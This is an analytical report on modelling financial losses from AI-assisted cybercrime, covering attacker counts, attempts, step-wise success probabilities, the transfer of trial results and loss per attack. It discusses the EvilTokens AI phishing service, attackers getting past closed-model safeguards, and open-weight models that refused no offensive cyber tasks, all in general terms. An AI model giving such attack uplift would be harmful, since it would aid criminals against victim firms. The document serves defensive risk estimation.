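An analyst who tracks only one type of attack can mistake a change in criminals' methods for a rise in the total number of attacks. In 2026 criminals took up device code phishing, in which the victim unknowingly approves the attacker's login on a genuine page, so the attacker never needs the password. The login-software company Okta cites a 15-fold increase in such attacks on Microsoft 365 users since the start of the year. It also saw signs that some attackers had switched from another kind of phishing. Suppose criminals launch 1,000 attacks a month of the old kind and 50 of the new. If the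 new kind grows 15-fold to 750 and every added attack replaces an old one, the total is still 1,050. Losses would rise only if the new kind succeeds more often or costs victims more.

Criminals also switch methods for reasons unrelated to AI. Murray and colleagues give the example of the ransomware group Cl0p, which used to steal and encrypt victims' files but now increasingly just steals them.

Attackers may also switch to larger victims. Murray and colleagues looked for this by modelling small and large targets separately. In their ransomware models, AI increased the number of attackers targeting small firms but hardly changed the number targeting large ones. In their models of infrastructure sabotage, the number targeting large facilities grew more. The separate models don't remove an attacker from the small-target count when he switches to large targets, so adding their results could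 count him twice.

### How many people can attack

The number of attackers who use AI is a product of four terms:

AI-assisted attackers = population × share willing × share capable × share with access to a useful model

Each share applies to the people who remain after the previous terms. In an invented example, 1% of a million people are willing to commit a certain crime, which leaves 10,000. Without AI, 2% of them are capable of it, which makes 200 attackers. AI raises the capable share to 6% among people with access to a useful model, but only half of the willing people have access. There are therefore 10,000 × 6% × 50% = 300 AI-assisted attackers. Of the 5,000 people without access, 2% are capable anyway, which adds 100 attackers. The total is 400, twice as many as without AI.

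AI tripled the capable share in this example but only doubled the number of attackers. If *a* is the share with access and *k* is the factor by which AI multiplies the capable share, then

r1 = 1 + a × (k − 1)

Here r1 = 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. The formula assumes that people with and without access are equally capable at baseline, and that the share willing to attack stays the same.

A human uplift trial can help estimate *k* but little else. RAND's trial made roughly the right comparison, between novices with and without AI, although solving a set challenge in eight hours is an imperfect measure of the ability to carry out a crime. The population in the formula should resemble the people in the trial. If AI helps untrained people less, applying a *k* measured on technically trained volunteers to all adults will overstate the number of new attackers.

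The trial gives no information about willingness, because its participants agreed to lawful research. Willingness also differs by crime. Someone who sends phishing emails may be unwilling to release a worm he can't control. Willingness may rise as attacks become easier and more profitable. If the willing share in the example grew from 1% to 1.2%, the number of attackers would be 2.4 times the baseline instead of 2 times.

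The ratio is not useful when the baseline is zero, because any multiple of zero is zero. Murray and colleagues mention amateurs attacking the control systems of a uranium processing plant, which one might assume nobody does today. In such cases, the analyst has to estimate the number of new attackers directly.

### How many attempts they make

Criminals with access to a model may not use it, and it may not help those who do. The Edinburgh researchers, for instance, found criminals who had tried AI tools without much benefit. The analyst therefore needs to estimate both the share of criminals who use AI and how many more attacks those users carry out as a result.

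If 100 groups each make 50 attempts a year, they make 5,000 in total. If 30 of those groups adopt AI and double their attempts, the total rises by 30%, to 6,500. An analyst who applied the doubling to all 100 groups would overestimate the total at 10,000.

This calculation assumes that, before adopting AI, the adopters made as many attempts on average as the other groups. If the 30 groups that adopt AI already made 60% of all attempts, doubling their activity raises the total by 60%. The adoption rate should therefore be weighted by attempts, and this weighted rate is harder to find out than the share of groups that use AI.

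Comparing criminals who adopt AI with those who don't could also overstate its effect, since a group that plans to expand has more reason to buy new tools. Measuring how each group's number of attacks changes after it adopts AI gives better evidence, particularly if that change can be compared with the change in similar groups without AI over the same period.

### Campaigns and attacks

One phishing operation may send emails to thousands of people. Murray and colleagues call this operation a "campaign" and reserve "attack" for an attempt on one target. The distinction matters most in their model of initial access brokers, criminals who break into networks and sell the access to others. In that model, they calculate the probability of success only from the steps against a single target.

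Confusing emails with campaigns when counting attacks causes very large errors. Suppose a broker runs ten campaigns a year, each with 2,000 emails, and one email in 1,000 leads to a break-in. The expected number of break-ins is 20 a year, and each campaign has about an 86% chance of producing at least one.

| Attempts counted as | Success probability used | Estimated break-ins a year |
|---|---|---|
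| 20,000 emails | 0.1% per email | 20 |
| 10 campaigns | 0.1% per email | 0.01 |
| 20,000 emails | 86% per campaign | About 17,300 |

Only the first row uses the same unit for both factors. Multiplying campaigns by the chance of success per campaign would also be consistent, but it would give about nine successful campaigns and leave out the number of victims in each.

AI may change the number of campaigns and their size by different amounts. If criminals use the time AI saves them to write better emails to fewer people, the success rate rises, and losses could increase even as phishing volume falls.

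### The EvilTokens phishing service

Detailed accounts of AI-assisted crime can provide evidence about attack volume. EvilTokens, which Microsoft took down in September 2026, is one example. The service sold phishing templates, hosting and an AI assistant, and Microsoft's *Unmasking EvilTokens* (2026) describes it as one of the leading services of its kind. It launched in February 2026 and was linked to more than 12,000 compromised inboxes at over 10,000 organisations, according to Microsoft figures reported in *Two arrested in UK after Microsoft takedown of ‘Eviltokens’ AI-chatbot for cybercriminals* (Greig, 2026).

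Besides writing emails, the AI assistant could summarise and translate the messages in an inbox that a customer had got into, find discussions of payments and suggest whom to impersonate. Microsoft told Greig that criminals used to spend days or weeks on this work and that the service did most of it automatically within minutes.

That saving could let each attacker make more attempts, which is the second route. The service probably also brought in new attackers. Okta says it gives low-skilled criminals most of what they need, and IntelFusions' *Microsoft disrupts AI phishing kit that hit 12,000 inboxes* (2026) reports that the seller offered video tutorials and paid for referrals. Customers paid $1,500 to start and $500 a month, or about $7,000 for the first year. That is more than the $1,000 budget of an OC1 operation but within the $10,000 budget of an OC2 operation. The "capable" share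 for such a crime therefore has to include people who can afford the service, whatever their skill.

We can't separate these routes using Microsoft's total unless we also know how many customers the service had and what they did before. If it had 200 customers, each compromised 60 inboxes on average, which would suggest a small number of prolific criminals. With 2,000 customers, the average would be six, and this larger group might include many newcomers.

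The total also doesn't isolate the effect of AI. The service combined AI with ready-made templates, customer support and a phishing technique that works without AI. Microsoft attributed an earlier, similar campaign's higher success rate to automation. The right comparison would be a similar service without the AI assistant, but the takedown didn't provide one. Daniel Woods of the cyber insurer Coalition sees growing evidence that automation contributes to email fraud (Woods 2026, *AI Is Changing Cybercrime*). However, the increase in insurance claims he describes began in late 2025, before EvilTokens launched.

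Different observers also counted different things:

| Observer | Count | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Over 12,000 inboxes at over 10,000 organisations | February to September 2026 |
| SpyCloud | Over 8,700 compromised accounts | Not stated with the count |
| Barracuda | Over 7 million device code attacks detected | Four weeks to April 2026 |

*See No EvilTokens* (Daniel, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) gives the SpyCloud figure, and Barracuda's *The EvilTokens phishing kit is driving the surge* (2026) gives the attack count. Dividing Microsoft's 12,000 inboxes by Barracuda's 7 million attacks gives 0.17%, but this isn't a success rate because the periods differ, and Barracuda counted all the device code attacks it detected while Microsoft counted break-ins linked to one service. Calculating a success rate would require counts of attempts and successes by the same attackers over the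 same months.

The count of 10,000 organisations may suit a loss model better than the count of 12,000 inboxes, because one fraud can involve two inboxes at the same firm. Both figures count break-ins, and some of those customers may never have stolen any money.

Growth rates for this kind of crime also depend heavily on when the counting starts and stops. The email security company Paubox reports that device code phishing rose 1,380%, to nearly 15 times its earlier level, between the second half of 2025 and the first four months of 2026. More than half of the incidents belonged to two coordinated waves. A count that ended before the second wave would have shown much less growth, so the thousands of incidents are weaker evidence of a trend than a count that large would usually be.

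### Other counts of attackers

AI companies, police and threat-intelligence firms publish counts that could help estimate the remaining terms, but each count covers only the crime its publisher can see.

| Source | What it counts | What it could inform | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies' misuse reports | Misuse the company detected on its own models | Adoption; tasks criminals use AI for | Undetected users; open-weight models |
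| Threat-intelligence reports | Attacks or groups seen by one firm | Trends in a type of attack | Victims who aren't customers |
| Police records | Complaints and arrests | A minimum number of victims | Unreported crimes; failed attempts |
| Ransomware leak sites | Victims whom criminals name in public | Successful ransomware attacks | Many victims who paid; failed attempts |

Misuse reports come closest to measuring adoption, but an increase in banned accounts may mean more criminals or better detection. The reports also don't give the share of criminals who use AI, because a company that finds 50 criminals among its users doesn't know how many others use other models or none. Adding up the accounts could overcount criminals, since a service like EvilTokens, which drew on several companies' models, could appear in several reports. It could also undercount them, since a single EvilTokens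 account could serve many of the service's customers.

These reports are better evidence that a type of misuse is possible than of how common it is. Murray and colleagues, for example, cite a 2025 Anthropic report to support their assumption that determined attackers could get past the safeguards of the best closed models.

Threat-intelligence firms see attacks made with and without AI, but usually have to infer which are which from what the attacker leaves behind. A well-written email, for example, could come from a model or a fluent criminal. Murray and colleagues suggest that future loss models use private incident records, such as those of Google's threat-intelligence teams. These records could include more failed attempts, but would still cover only detected attacks.

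The number of arrests is a poor measure of the number of attacks. For example, London's Metropolitan Police arrested two alleged operators of EvilTokens, a service linked to more than 12,000 break-ins. The number of complaints is closer to a count of victims, but it rises when reporting becomes easier and leaves out firms that keep quiet to protect their reputation.

Ransomware groups use leak sites to pressure victims, so they mostly name those who haven't paid. If criminals successfully attack 100 firms a month and half the firms pay, the sites list about 50. If only a quarter pay, the sites list 75, an increase of 50% with no change in the number of attacks. Criminals can also exaggerate their claims or repeat old ones. The number of sites is a poor measure of how many attackers there are, because one hacker may work with several groups and a group can return under a new name.

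### Access to capable models

Murray and colleagues assume that every attacker has unrestricted access to the AI's capabilities, and suggest that later risk models could multiply by the probability of getting that access. That probability should multiply only the increase in losses, since attackers without access can still attack as they did before. Suppose unrestricted AI would multiply expected losses by four, and a quarter of attackers have access and are typical of all attackers. Expected losses then rise to 1 + 0.25 × (4 − 1) = 1.75 times the baseline. Multiplying the whole result by 25% would give 4 × 0.25 = 1, as if AI had no effect.

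Access to closed models depends on the developer's safeguards, including refusals, monitoring and bans. Open-weight models, whose weights are public, have few of these safeguards. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive cyber tasks that SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Nearly all attackers who can set up and pay for such a model probably have access to capabilities at that level.

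Safeguards on the best closed models mostly delay attackers' access to similar capabilities, and the length of the delay depends on how far open-weight models lag behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an October 2026 finding that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its index of cyber capability, scored as high as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

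AISI's lower figure comes from single tasks, and its higher figure comes from multi-step attacks on simulated networks. The longer lag may matter more for novices, who need help connecting the steps, but AISI has fewer networks than tasks and so considers this evidence weaker. AISI also warns that its result doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match the large jump that closed models made in April 2026.

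The longer open-weight models lag behind closed ones, the fewer attacks a new closed model adds in its first year. Suppose the new model triples the capable share (*k* = 3), and 10% of willing attackers get past its safeguards. The number of attackers is then 1.2 times the baseline. When an open-weight model catches up, everyone has access and the number rises to three times the baseline. With a lag of four months, the average over the first year is 2.4 times the baseline, and with seven months it is 1.95. Both averages are too high if criminals take time to adopt the new model.

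Developers can also try to make the open-weight model itself less useful to attackers. The Chinese company Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. It also removed such material from the environments in which the model practised tasks, while keeping general coding skills, according to Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores on Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws:

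| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the data removal | 90.5% |

Removing attack material doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor. General coding skill seems to carry over to hacking, which limits what a developer can achieve by removing attack material alone.

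Attackers can choose among models, so the highest score among open models matters more than the score of Moonshot's own model. They could already use DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, the model in Yu and colleagues' trial. Releasing Kimi without removing the data would have raised the highest of these open-model scores from 85.7% to 90.5%, while the actual release left it unchanged. This fits Moonshot's stated aim, quoted by Baptista, of not extending "the absolute frontier of cyber capability" with open weights. In a loss model, the benefit of removing the data is at most the effect of those 4.8 percentage points, and it lasts only until another developer releases a better open model.

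Price is a weaker barrier than safeguards. AISI estimated that a long run against a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek V4-Pro also got less far. But Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per exploit. That is the whole budget of an OC1 operation but only a tenth of an OC2 budget.

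### Limits other than skill

The tasks that AI doesn't speed up limit how much faster an attack can become. Suppose an email fraud takes ten days, of which the criminal spends five reading the stolen inbox. Even if AI makes the reading hundreds of times faster, the fraud still takes more than five days, so he can commit at most twice as many frauds in the same time. If the reading took only two of the ten days, the increase would be at most 25%.

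Much of the remaining work is receiving and moving money. In a case that Woods describes, criminals used a deepfake of a chief executive to persuade an employee to transfer $190,000 to a bank account in Hong Kong. They also needed an account that could receive the payment and a way to move the money on before anyone froze it. If AI increased thefts faster than launderers could handle them, launderers would probably charge more, which would make further thefts less attractive.

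Ransomware groups also need people to negotiate with victims. Suppose a group breaks into 40 firms a year and has enough people to negotiate with 50. If AI doubles its break-ins to 80, the number of negotiations rises by only 25%. The other 30 firms may still lose business and have to pay for repairs, so the limit reduces ransom income more than it reduces victims' losses. AI could also raise the limit, since language models can write and translate messages.

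Infrastructure also limits the number of attacks, and defenders can disrupt it. EvilTokens depended on outside hosting, cloud services and AI tools. Greig reports that Microsoft and its partners seized 50 of its websites and disabled 150 other domains. A shared service lets many low-skilled criminals attack, but one takedown can interrupt them all. How much the takedown reduces a year's attacks depends on how quickly customers find another service.

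Fear of arrest affects both criminals' willingness to attack and the number of attacks they attempt. If each attack carries an independent 0.5% chance of leading to arrest, a criminal who makes 50 attacks a year has a 22% chance of being caught that year, and one who makes 100 has a 39% chance. So a criminal may use the time AI saves to earn the same amount with less work instead of attacking more. But AI could also reduce the risk per attack if it helps him make fewer mistakes.

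Murray and colleagues used language models as estimators, and the models' output also listed the risk of detection by police and a lack of infrastructure as limits on attempts per attacker. Those limits are plausible, but the output is not evidence from criminals. Records of how much time criminal groups spend on each task, perhaps from seized servers or leaked chats, would show more directly which limit they reach first.

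## From study results to the chance that an attack succeeds

Success probability is the factor in the loss formula that trials of AI assistance come closest to measuring. But an analyst can't put a trial result straight into a loss model, because in most trials volunteers attempt some of the steps of an attack on a practice network, while the probability in the model is the chance that a criminal completes every step against a real firm.

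### Multiplying the steps

For an attack that needs all of its *n* steps, the chain rule of probability gives

P(success) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × … × P(step *n*, given all earlier steps)

Take an invented data theft with four steps:

| Step | Chance of success, given the earlier steps |
|---|---|
| Get into the network | 25% |
| Take control of more machines | 60% |
| Find valuable data | 50% |
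| Copy the data out | 80% |
| Whole attack | 6% |

Murray and colleagues estimate the chance that an attacker completes each step given only that they completed the previous one. This loses no information, because an attacker who has completed one step must already have completed all the earlier ones.

A step may itself involve several techniques, which Murray and colleagues combine in one of three ways. Suppose technique A works 30% of the time and technique B 20%, independently of each other, and AI then doubles B's rate to 40%:

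| Combination | Meaning | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | The attacker needs both | 6% | 12% |
| OR | Either is enough, and he can try both | 44% | 58% |
| CHOICE | Either is enough, but he can try only one | 30% | 40% |

The OR figures come from P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B), and the CHOICE figures assume that the attacker picks the better technique. Doubling B's rate doubles the chance of completing the step only if he needs both techniques; otherwise it raises the chance by about a third. If one defence blocks both techniques, trying both helps less than the OR formula implies.

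### Choosing a scale for the transfer

Now suppose that, in a hypothetical trial, AI raises success at the second step of the data theft from 30% to 50%. The field baseline, meaning the success rate of real attackers without AI, is 60%. The analyst has to decide which property of the trial result stays the same when the baseline changes. Medical statisticians face the same problem when they apply a drug trial to patients unlike those in the trial, and they use at least four measures:

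| Measure kept constant | Value in the trial | Result at a 60% baseline | Result at a 5% baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk difference (change in percentage points) | +20 points | 80% | 25% |
| Risk ratio (ratio of success rates) | 1.67 | 100% | 8% |
| Odds ratio (ratio of odds of success) | 2.33 | 78% | 11% |
| Survival ratio (ratio of failure rates) | 0.71 | 71% | 32% |

The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. In the trial, they rise from 0.3/0.7 = 0.43 to 0.5/0.5 = 1, a ratio of 2.33. Multiplying the field odds of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 by this ratio gives 3.5, a probability of 3.5/4.5 = 78%. If the other steps stay the same, the chance that the whole attack succeeds rises from 6% to 7.8%, or 1.3 times the baseline. Applying the trial's risk ratio of 0.5/0.3 = 1.67 instead would raise it to 10%.

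With a baseline above 60%, the risk ratio would predict a success rate above 100%. *Pitfalls of using the risk ratio in meta‐analysis* notes that analysts who use the risk ratio have to impose a limit themselves, whereas odds ratios need none. The two ratios nearly agree when all the probabilities are below about 10%. The trial's success rates were 30% and 50%, so the ratios differ even when the field baseline is low, as the last column shows.

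*Shall we count the living or the dead?* (Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues, 2021) connects the choice of measure to how a treatment works. Its examples are medical, but the reasoning also applies to hacking. If 40% of attackers fail because they lack some piece of knowledge, and other obstacles independently stop half of all attackers, then 60% × 50% = 30% succeed. If AI supplies the knowledge, 50% succeed. The risk ratio will be the same in any group where 40% lack that knowledge. But if 60% of real attackers succeed without AI, and 40% lack the knowledge, then they must face no other obstacles, which is hard to believe. More likely, fewer of them lack the knowledge, so AI helps them less.

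AI might instead open a separate route that works for two attackers in seven, whether or not they would have succeeded anyway. AI would then cut the failure rate by two-sevenths in every group, so the survival ratio would stay constant. Huitfeldt and colleagues prefer this measure for treatments that make an outcome more likely, so 71% is a serious alternative to 78%. At a 5% baseline, however, a constant survival ratio implies that the success rate jumps to 32%. That assumes the AI's route works as often against hard targets as against easy ones, but whatever makes a target hard for people would probably hinder the AI too.

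The risk difference has the weakest support. *Risk Ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2023) uses data on blood-pressure treatment as an example. Treatment multiplied the risk of stroke by 0.6 in both low-risk and higher-risk patients, but it lowered the risk by 0.6 percentage points in the first group and 8 in the second. Applying one group's risk difference to the other would have been badly wrong. *Empirical comparisons of heterogeneity magnitudes* (Zhao, Slate and colleagues, 2022) examined 64,929 medical meta-analyses, each of which pools studies of one question. Risk differences varied more from study to study than risk ratios or odds ratios, which were about equally stable. There are too few hacking trials to repeat that comparison.

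The odds ratio is a reasonable default. It always gives a probability between 0 and 1, and in both columns of the table its result lies between those of the risk ratio and the survival ratio. Those two results can serve as a range, though it can be wide. For access to the internal network in Yu and colleagues' trial (15% without AI, 65% with it), the risk ratio is 4.3 but the odds ratio is 10.5. At a field baseline of 5%, the risk ratio gives 22%, the odds ratio 36% and the survival ratio 61%. All the measures agree when the trial and the field have the same baseline, so researchers could avoid most of this uncertainty by making their tasks about as hard as real ones.

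### Adjusting for skill, defenders and adoption

A trial's average effect applies to its own mix of participants. Suppose half the volunteers in the hypothetical trial were novices, whose success rate rose from 10% to 40%, and half were experienced, whose rate rose from 50% to 60%. These rates average to the 30% and 50% above. If only experienced criminals carry out this kind of data theft, the analyst should use the experienced group's odds ratio, which is 1.5 instead of 2.33. The estimate for the step falls from 78% to 69%.

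For a mixed population of attackers, Colnet and colleagues describe a method that works with any of the measures. The analyst predicts the success rate for each group, then averages the predictions, weighting each by the group's share of the real population. Averaging the groups' odds ratios instead would not work. Here they are 6 and 1.5, which average 3.75, but the odds ratio for the whole trial is 2.33.

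The evidence that novices gain more from AI is mixed. RAND's trial suggested that they do, but its estimates are imprecise. In the NeuroGrid contest, the solve rate of AI-assisted teams was 3.2 times that of other teams overall and 1.7 times among the top 5%, according to Channel Insider's *Hack the Box*. Yet some weaker teams were 12.5% slower with AI, and IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that the large productivity gains went to experienced groups. These findings can be consistent, since elite teams may gain mainly in speed and others mainly in what they can solve.

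AI can also lower the average success probability by bringing in less able attackers. Suppose 100 experienced criminals make one attempt each and 6% succeed. If AI adds 100 newcomers who also make one attempt each and 1% succeed, the average falls to 3.5% and total successes rise from six to seven. An analyst who doubled the number of attackers but left the success probability at 6% would predict 12 successes.

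If the trial had no defenders, their effect has to be accounted for separately. A field baseline taken from real attacks already includes that effect, so it should not be subtracted again. But the trial's odds ratio applies only to the technical part of the step. Suppose 75% of attackers would complete the step if nobody interfered, and defenders stop a fifth of those, which gives the 60% baseline. An odds ratio of 1.5 raises the 75% to 82%, and if defenders still stop a fifth, 65% of attackers succeed.

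If AI made attackers easier to notice and defenders stopped 30% of them, the chance of success would be 57%, below the baseline. In Yu and colleagues' trial, people with AI took 505 actions against machines or networks outside the permitted scope, compared with eight by people without it. Four participants accounted for 87% of the 505. Criminals have no permitted scope, but such stray activity gives defenders more to detect. A faster attack, however, gives them less time to react.

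Finally, not every attacker uses AI. If AI-assisted attackers make 40% of the attempts that reach this step, the step's average success rate is 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 65% = 62%. The share should be specific to this step, since a criminal may use AI to write emails and do the rest by hand. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) at Anthropic mapped the activity of 832 accounts to ATT&CK. Their mapping can help show which steps misusers want help with.

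Applied in turn, the adjustments shrink the effect considerably:

| Estimate | Step | Whole attack | Ratio to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field baseline | 60% | 6.0% | 1 |
| Trial odds ratio of 2.33 | 78% | 7.8% | 1.30 |
| Odds ratio for experienced attackers | 69% | 6.9% | 1.15 |
| Defenders stop a fifth | 65% | 6.5% | 1.09 |
| AI used in 40% of attempts | 62% | 6.2% | 1.04 |

Some corrections could raise the estimate. Adjusting for skill could do so if the real attackers were less experienced than the volunteers. AI may also help at several steps, and a ratio of 1.3 at each of four steps gives a combined ratio of about 2.9.

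### Easy steps and bottlenecks

AI can add more at steps where attackers fail more often without it. If a step succeeds with probability *p*, making it certain to succeed multiplies the whole attack's chance of success by 1/*p*. In the data theft, a guaranteed way into the network would raise the overall chance of success from 6% to 24%, while a guaranteed way of copying out the data would raise it only to 7.5%.

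In Yu and colleagues' network, everyone got into the outer zone, so AI could raise the success rate only at the next barrier. The agent working alone never passed that barrier but made 22 valid findings. A loss model that measured skill by the number of findings would have rated the agent above most of the people who passed the barrier.

Murray and colleagues did not ask experts about AI's effect on any step with a baseline probability of at least 85%, because making one such step certain would multiply an attack's overall chance of success by at most 1.18. Several such steps together can have a larger effect. If five steps each have an 85% chance of success, the chance of completing all five is 44%, so an AI that made all five certain would multiply the attack's chance of success by 2.25.

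*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) identifies bottlenecks by money and time instead of probability. Researchers at Google DeepMind asked ten of Google's offensive security experts to estimate the money and days of work that a colleague of median skill would need, without AI, to repeat each phase of 13 major attacks, including the WannaCry worm and the 2017 Equifax breach. The researchers call a phase a bottleneck if it takes at least 10% of the attack's total resources.

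| Phase | Cases in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of resources |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponization (preparing the malicious code) | 9 | 36% |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19% |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 18% |
| Exploitation | 4 | 10% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8% |
| Command and control | 3 | 6% |
| Installation | 2 | 3% |

If AI made weaponization free, an attack with these average shares would cost 36% less, and the same budget would pay for about 1.6 times as many attacks. If AI made installation free instead, the budget would pay for only 3% more attacks. An average skill score would not show this difference. Rodriguez and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, an early 2025 model, on 50 challenges, and it solved 22% of them. It solved 40% of the operational security challenges, which include avoiding detection, and 6% of the challenges on exploiting vulnerabilities. Those scores are long out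 of date, but the method still works with newer models.

The cost shares come from a few exceptional attacks. Leaving out just the SolarWinds espionage campaign reduces the share for actions on objectives from 18% to 11%. Ordinary ransomware groups, which can buy tools and access, may have quite different bottlenecks.

Attackers also don't necessarily fail often in an expensive phase. A criminal may spend weeks writing malicious code that nearly always works, and saving those weeks lets him attack more often but doesn't make each attack more likely to succeed. Murray and colleagues put more weight on the likelihood of each step than on its cost, which suits an estimate of success probability. Cost is more useful for estimating attempts per attacker. For either estimate, researchers can decide which tasks to test by finding the bottlenecks first, and Aguirre and colleagues recommend concentrating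 measurement on those bottlenecks.

### Dependent steps and partial success

The chain rule multiplies each step's chance of success given that the earlier steps succeeded, so it works even when the steps aren't independent. Multiplying each step's overall average instead can give the wrong answer. Suppose an attack has two steps, and attackers complete each step 90% of the time at the half of firms with weak defences and 10% of the time at the other half. Each step's average success rate is 50%, and multiplying these averages gives 25% for the whole attack. The true figure is (81% + 1%) / 2 = 41%, because most attackers who pass the first step are at a firm with weak defences, where they are likely to pass the second.

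Assuming the steps are independent can also distort the estimated uplift. If AI raises the 10% chances to 30%, the average for each step becomes 60%, and multiplying the averages gives a rise from 25% to 36%, a factor of 1.44. The true rise is from 41% to 45%, a factor of 1.1.

Success at one step is also correlated with success at the next because a criminal who uses AI at one step probably uses it at the other. Suppose AI raises the chance of success from 50% to 80% at each of two steps, and half the attackers use it at both while the other half use it at neither. The whole attack succeeds 25% of the time without AI and 64% of the time with it, an average of 44.5%. Averaging within each step first gives 65% × 65%, or about 42%, which is too low. The analyst should therefore calculate the chance that the whole attack succeeds for each group before averaging the groups.

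Trials also have trouble measuring AI's effect on later steps because AI changes who reaches them. RAND's novices gained most on the first questions. If AI gets weaker participants past those questions, the people who reach later ones with AI will be less skilled on average than those who reach them without it. Comparing only these remaining participants could make AI look useless even if it helps everyone. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing everyone who started, or by randomly assigning AI again at the later step.

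Treating each step as either a success or a failure also loses information. Suppose that without AI, 10% of attempts steal all of a firm's valuable files and 20% steal half of them, while with AI, 10% still steal everything but 40% steal half. If losses are proportional to the files stolen, AI raises the expected loss per attempt by half. An analyst who counts only complete thefts as successes would miss this increase, because the success rate stays at 10%. If the analyst counts any theft as a success, the rate rises from 30% to 50%, but the estimated loss per success must also be reduced, because the average theft shrinks from 67% of the files to 60%.

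Partial failures can matter later in the attack. Murray and colleagues give the example of an attacker who gets in but leaks identifying information on the way. The step succeeds, but the leak may make it easier for a defender to stop the next one. They acknowledge that their models leave out such effects.

### Counting each benefit once

A time limit can make faster work look like greater skill. Suppose AI only speeds people up, and everyone works on a target until they succeed or eight hours have passed. If their chance of success in each hour is constant, working 1.94 times as fast raises success within eight hours from 30% to 50%. With 40 hours per target, the rates would be 83% and 97%, a gap of 14 percentage points instead of 20. Part of the effect on access in Yu and colleagues' eight-hour trial may therefore come from faster work.

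If there are enough targets, this benefit multiplies the number of successful attacks by 1.94. The probability of success within eight hours rises by a factor of 1.67, and the number of attempts rises by a factor of 1.17 because attackers who succeed sooner move on sooner. If criminals keep working on each target until they succeed, instead of giving up after eight hours, the entire 1.94-fold increase comes from more attempts. An analyst who multiplies the 1.67 by 1.94 counts the same benefit twice and predicts 3.2 times as many successes.

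To avoid such errors, the analyst should estimate the change in each factor with the other three held at baseline. As a check, the analyst can work through a typical attacker's year with and without AI. The ratio of successful attacks in the two years should equal the attempts ratio times the success ratio.

The same rule applies between steps. When Murray and colleagues set the chance that reconnaissance succeeds to 100%, they count any benefit from AI-improved research in the step it affects, for example as more employees clicking on an email. They sometimes treat evading defences the same way, because an attacker who completes the other steps must already have avoided being stopped.

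A score that combines several factors needs to be split into those factors before it is used in a loss model. Rodriguez and colleagues propose a "cost differential score" based on the time a task takes, the AI's success rate, the expertise the task requires and how easily the AI can repeat it on other targets. Time and ease of repetition belong in the estimate of how many attacks are attempted, required expertise mostly affects the number of attackers, and only the success rate belongs in the probability that an attack succeeds.

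These are the assumptions an analyst needs to get from a trial to success probability, with the evidence for each:

| Assumption | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The chosen measure, such as the odds ratio, is the same in the trial and the field | Indirect: Zhao and colleagues found risk ratios and odds ratios about equally stable in medicine |
| The analyst knows how the effect varies with skill | Mixed: RAND's differences are imprecise, and contest teams chose whether to use AI |
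| Attackers' AI is about as good as the trial's | Often false: agents from April 2026 solved every challenge in RAND's trial, according to Sperisen and colleagues |
| Defenders stop AI-assisted attackers as often as others | Very little: most trials and simulated networks have no active defenders |
| The analyst knows how many attempts use AI at each step | Weak: Guru and colleagues cover accounts on one company's models |
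| Each step's probability applies to attackers who completed the earlier steps | Moderate for the network in Yu and colleagues' trial; otherwise mostly expert judgement |
| Each step either succeeds or fails | A simplification, as Murray and colleagues acknowledge |
| The trial's time limit resembles the time criminals spend on a target | Little: trials lasted about a day, and criminals can take longer |

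## How AI changes the loss from a successful attack

The last factor in the loss formula is loss per success, and r4 is the ratio by which AI changes it. An analyst who sets r4 to one assumes that a successful attack causes the same loss with AI as without it. No published study appears to test this by comparing victims' losses from attacks with and without AI. The assumption could easily be wrong, because loss has several components and AI could raise some while lowering others.

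### The components of loss

| Component | How AI could raise it | How AI could lower it | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ransom or theft | Richer victims; more damaging threats | More attacks on small firms | Ransoms by size of victim |
| Recovery | Faster spread to more machines | Quicker repairs | Victim surveys that don't separate out AI |
| Interruption | Wider shutdowns | Earlier detection, faster restoration | Recovery times, single cases |
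| Liability | Theft of more sensitive records | Faster tracing of whose data the attacker took | Settlements after single breaches |
| Effects on third parties | Attacks through shared suppliers | Earlier warnings to customers | Single cases |

Ransoms depend heavily on the victim's revenue. *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), by the security company Sophos, surveyed 2,158 organisations that had suffered a ransomware attack in the previous year. The median payment was $50,000 among those with revenue below $50 million and $5.7 million among those with revenue above $5 billion.

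Suppose these figures were the average payments of small and large victims, and two in every 100 paying victims were large. The average payment would be $163,000. If AI helped criminals find better targets and the share of large victims doubled to 4%, the average would rise to $276,000, or 1.7 times the baseline. If AI instead doubled the number of attacks by adding only small victims, the average would fall to $106,500, but total payments would still rise by 31%.

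Murray and colleagues use "target uplift" to mean an improved ability to attack larger, richer and better defended victims. They estimated the loss per successful AI-assisted attack rather than measuring it.

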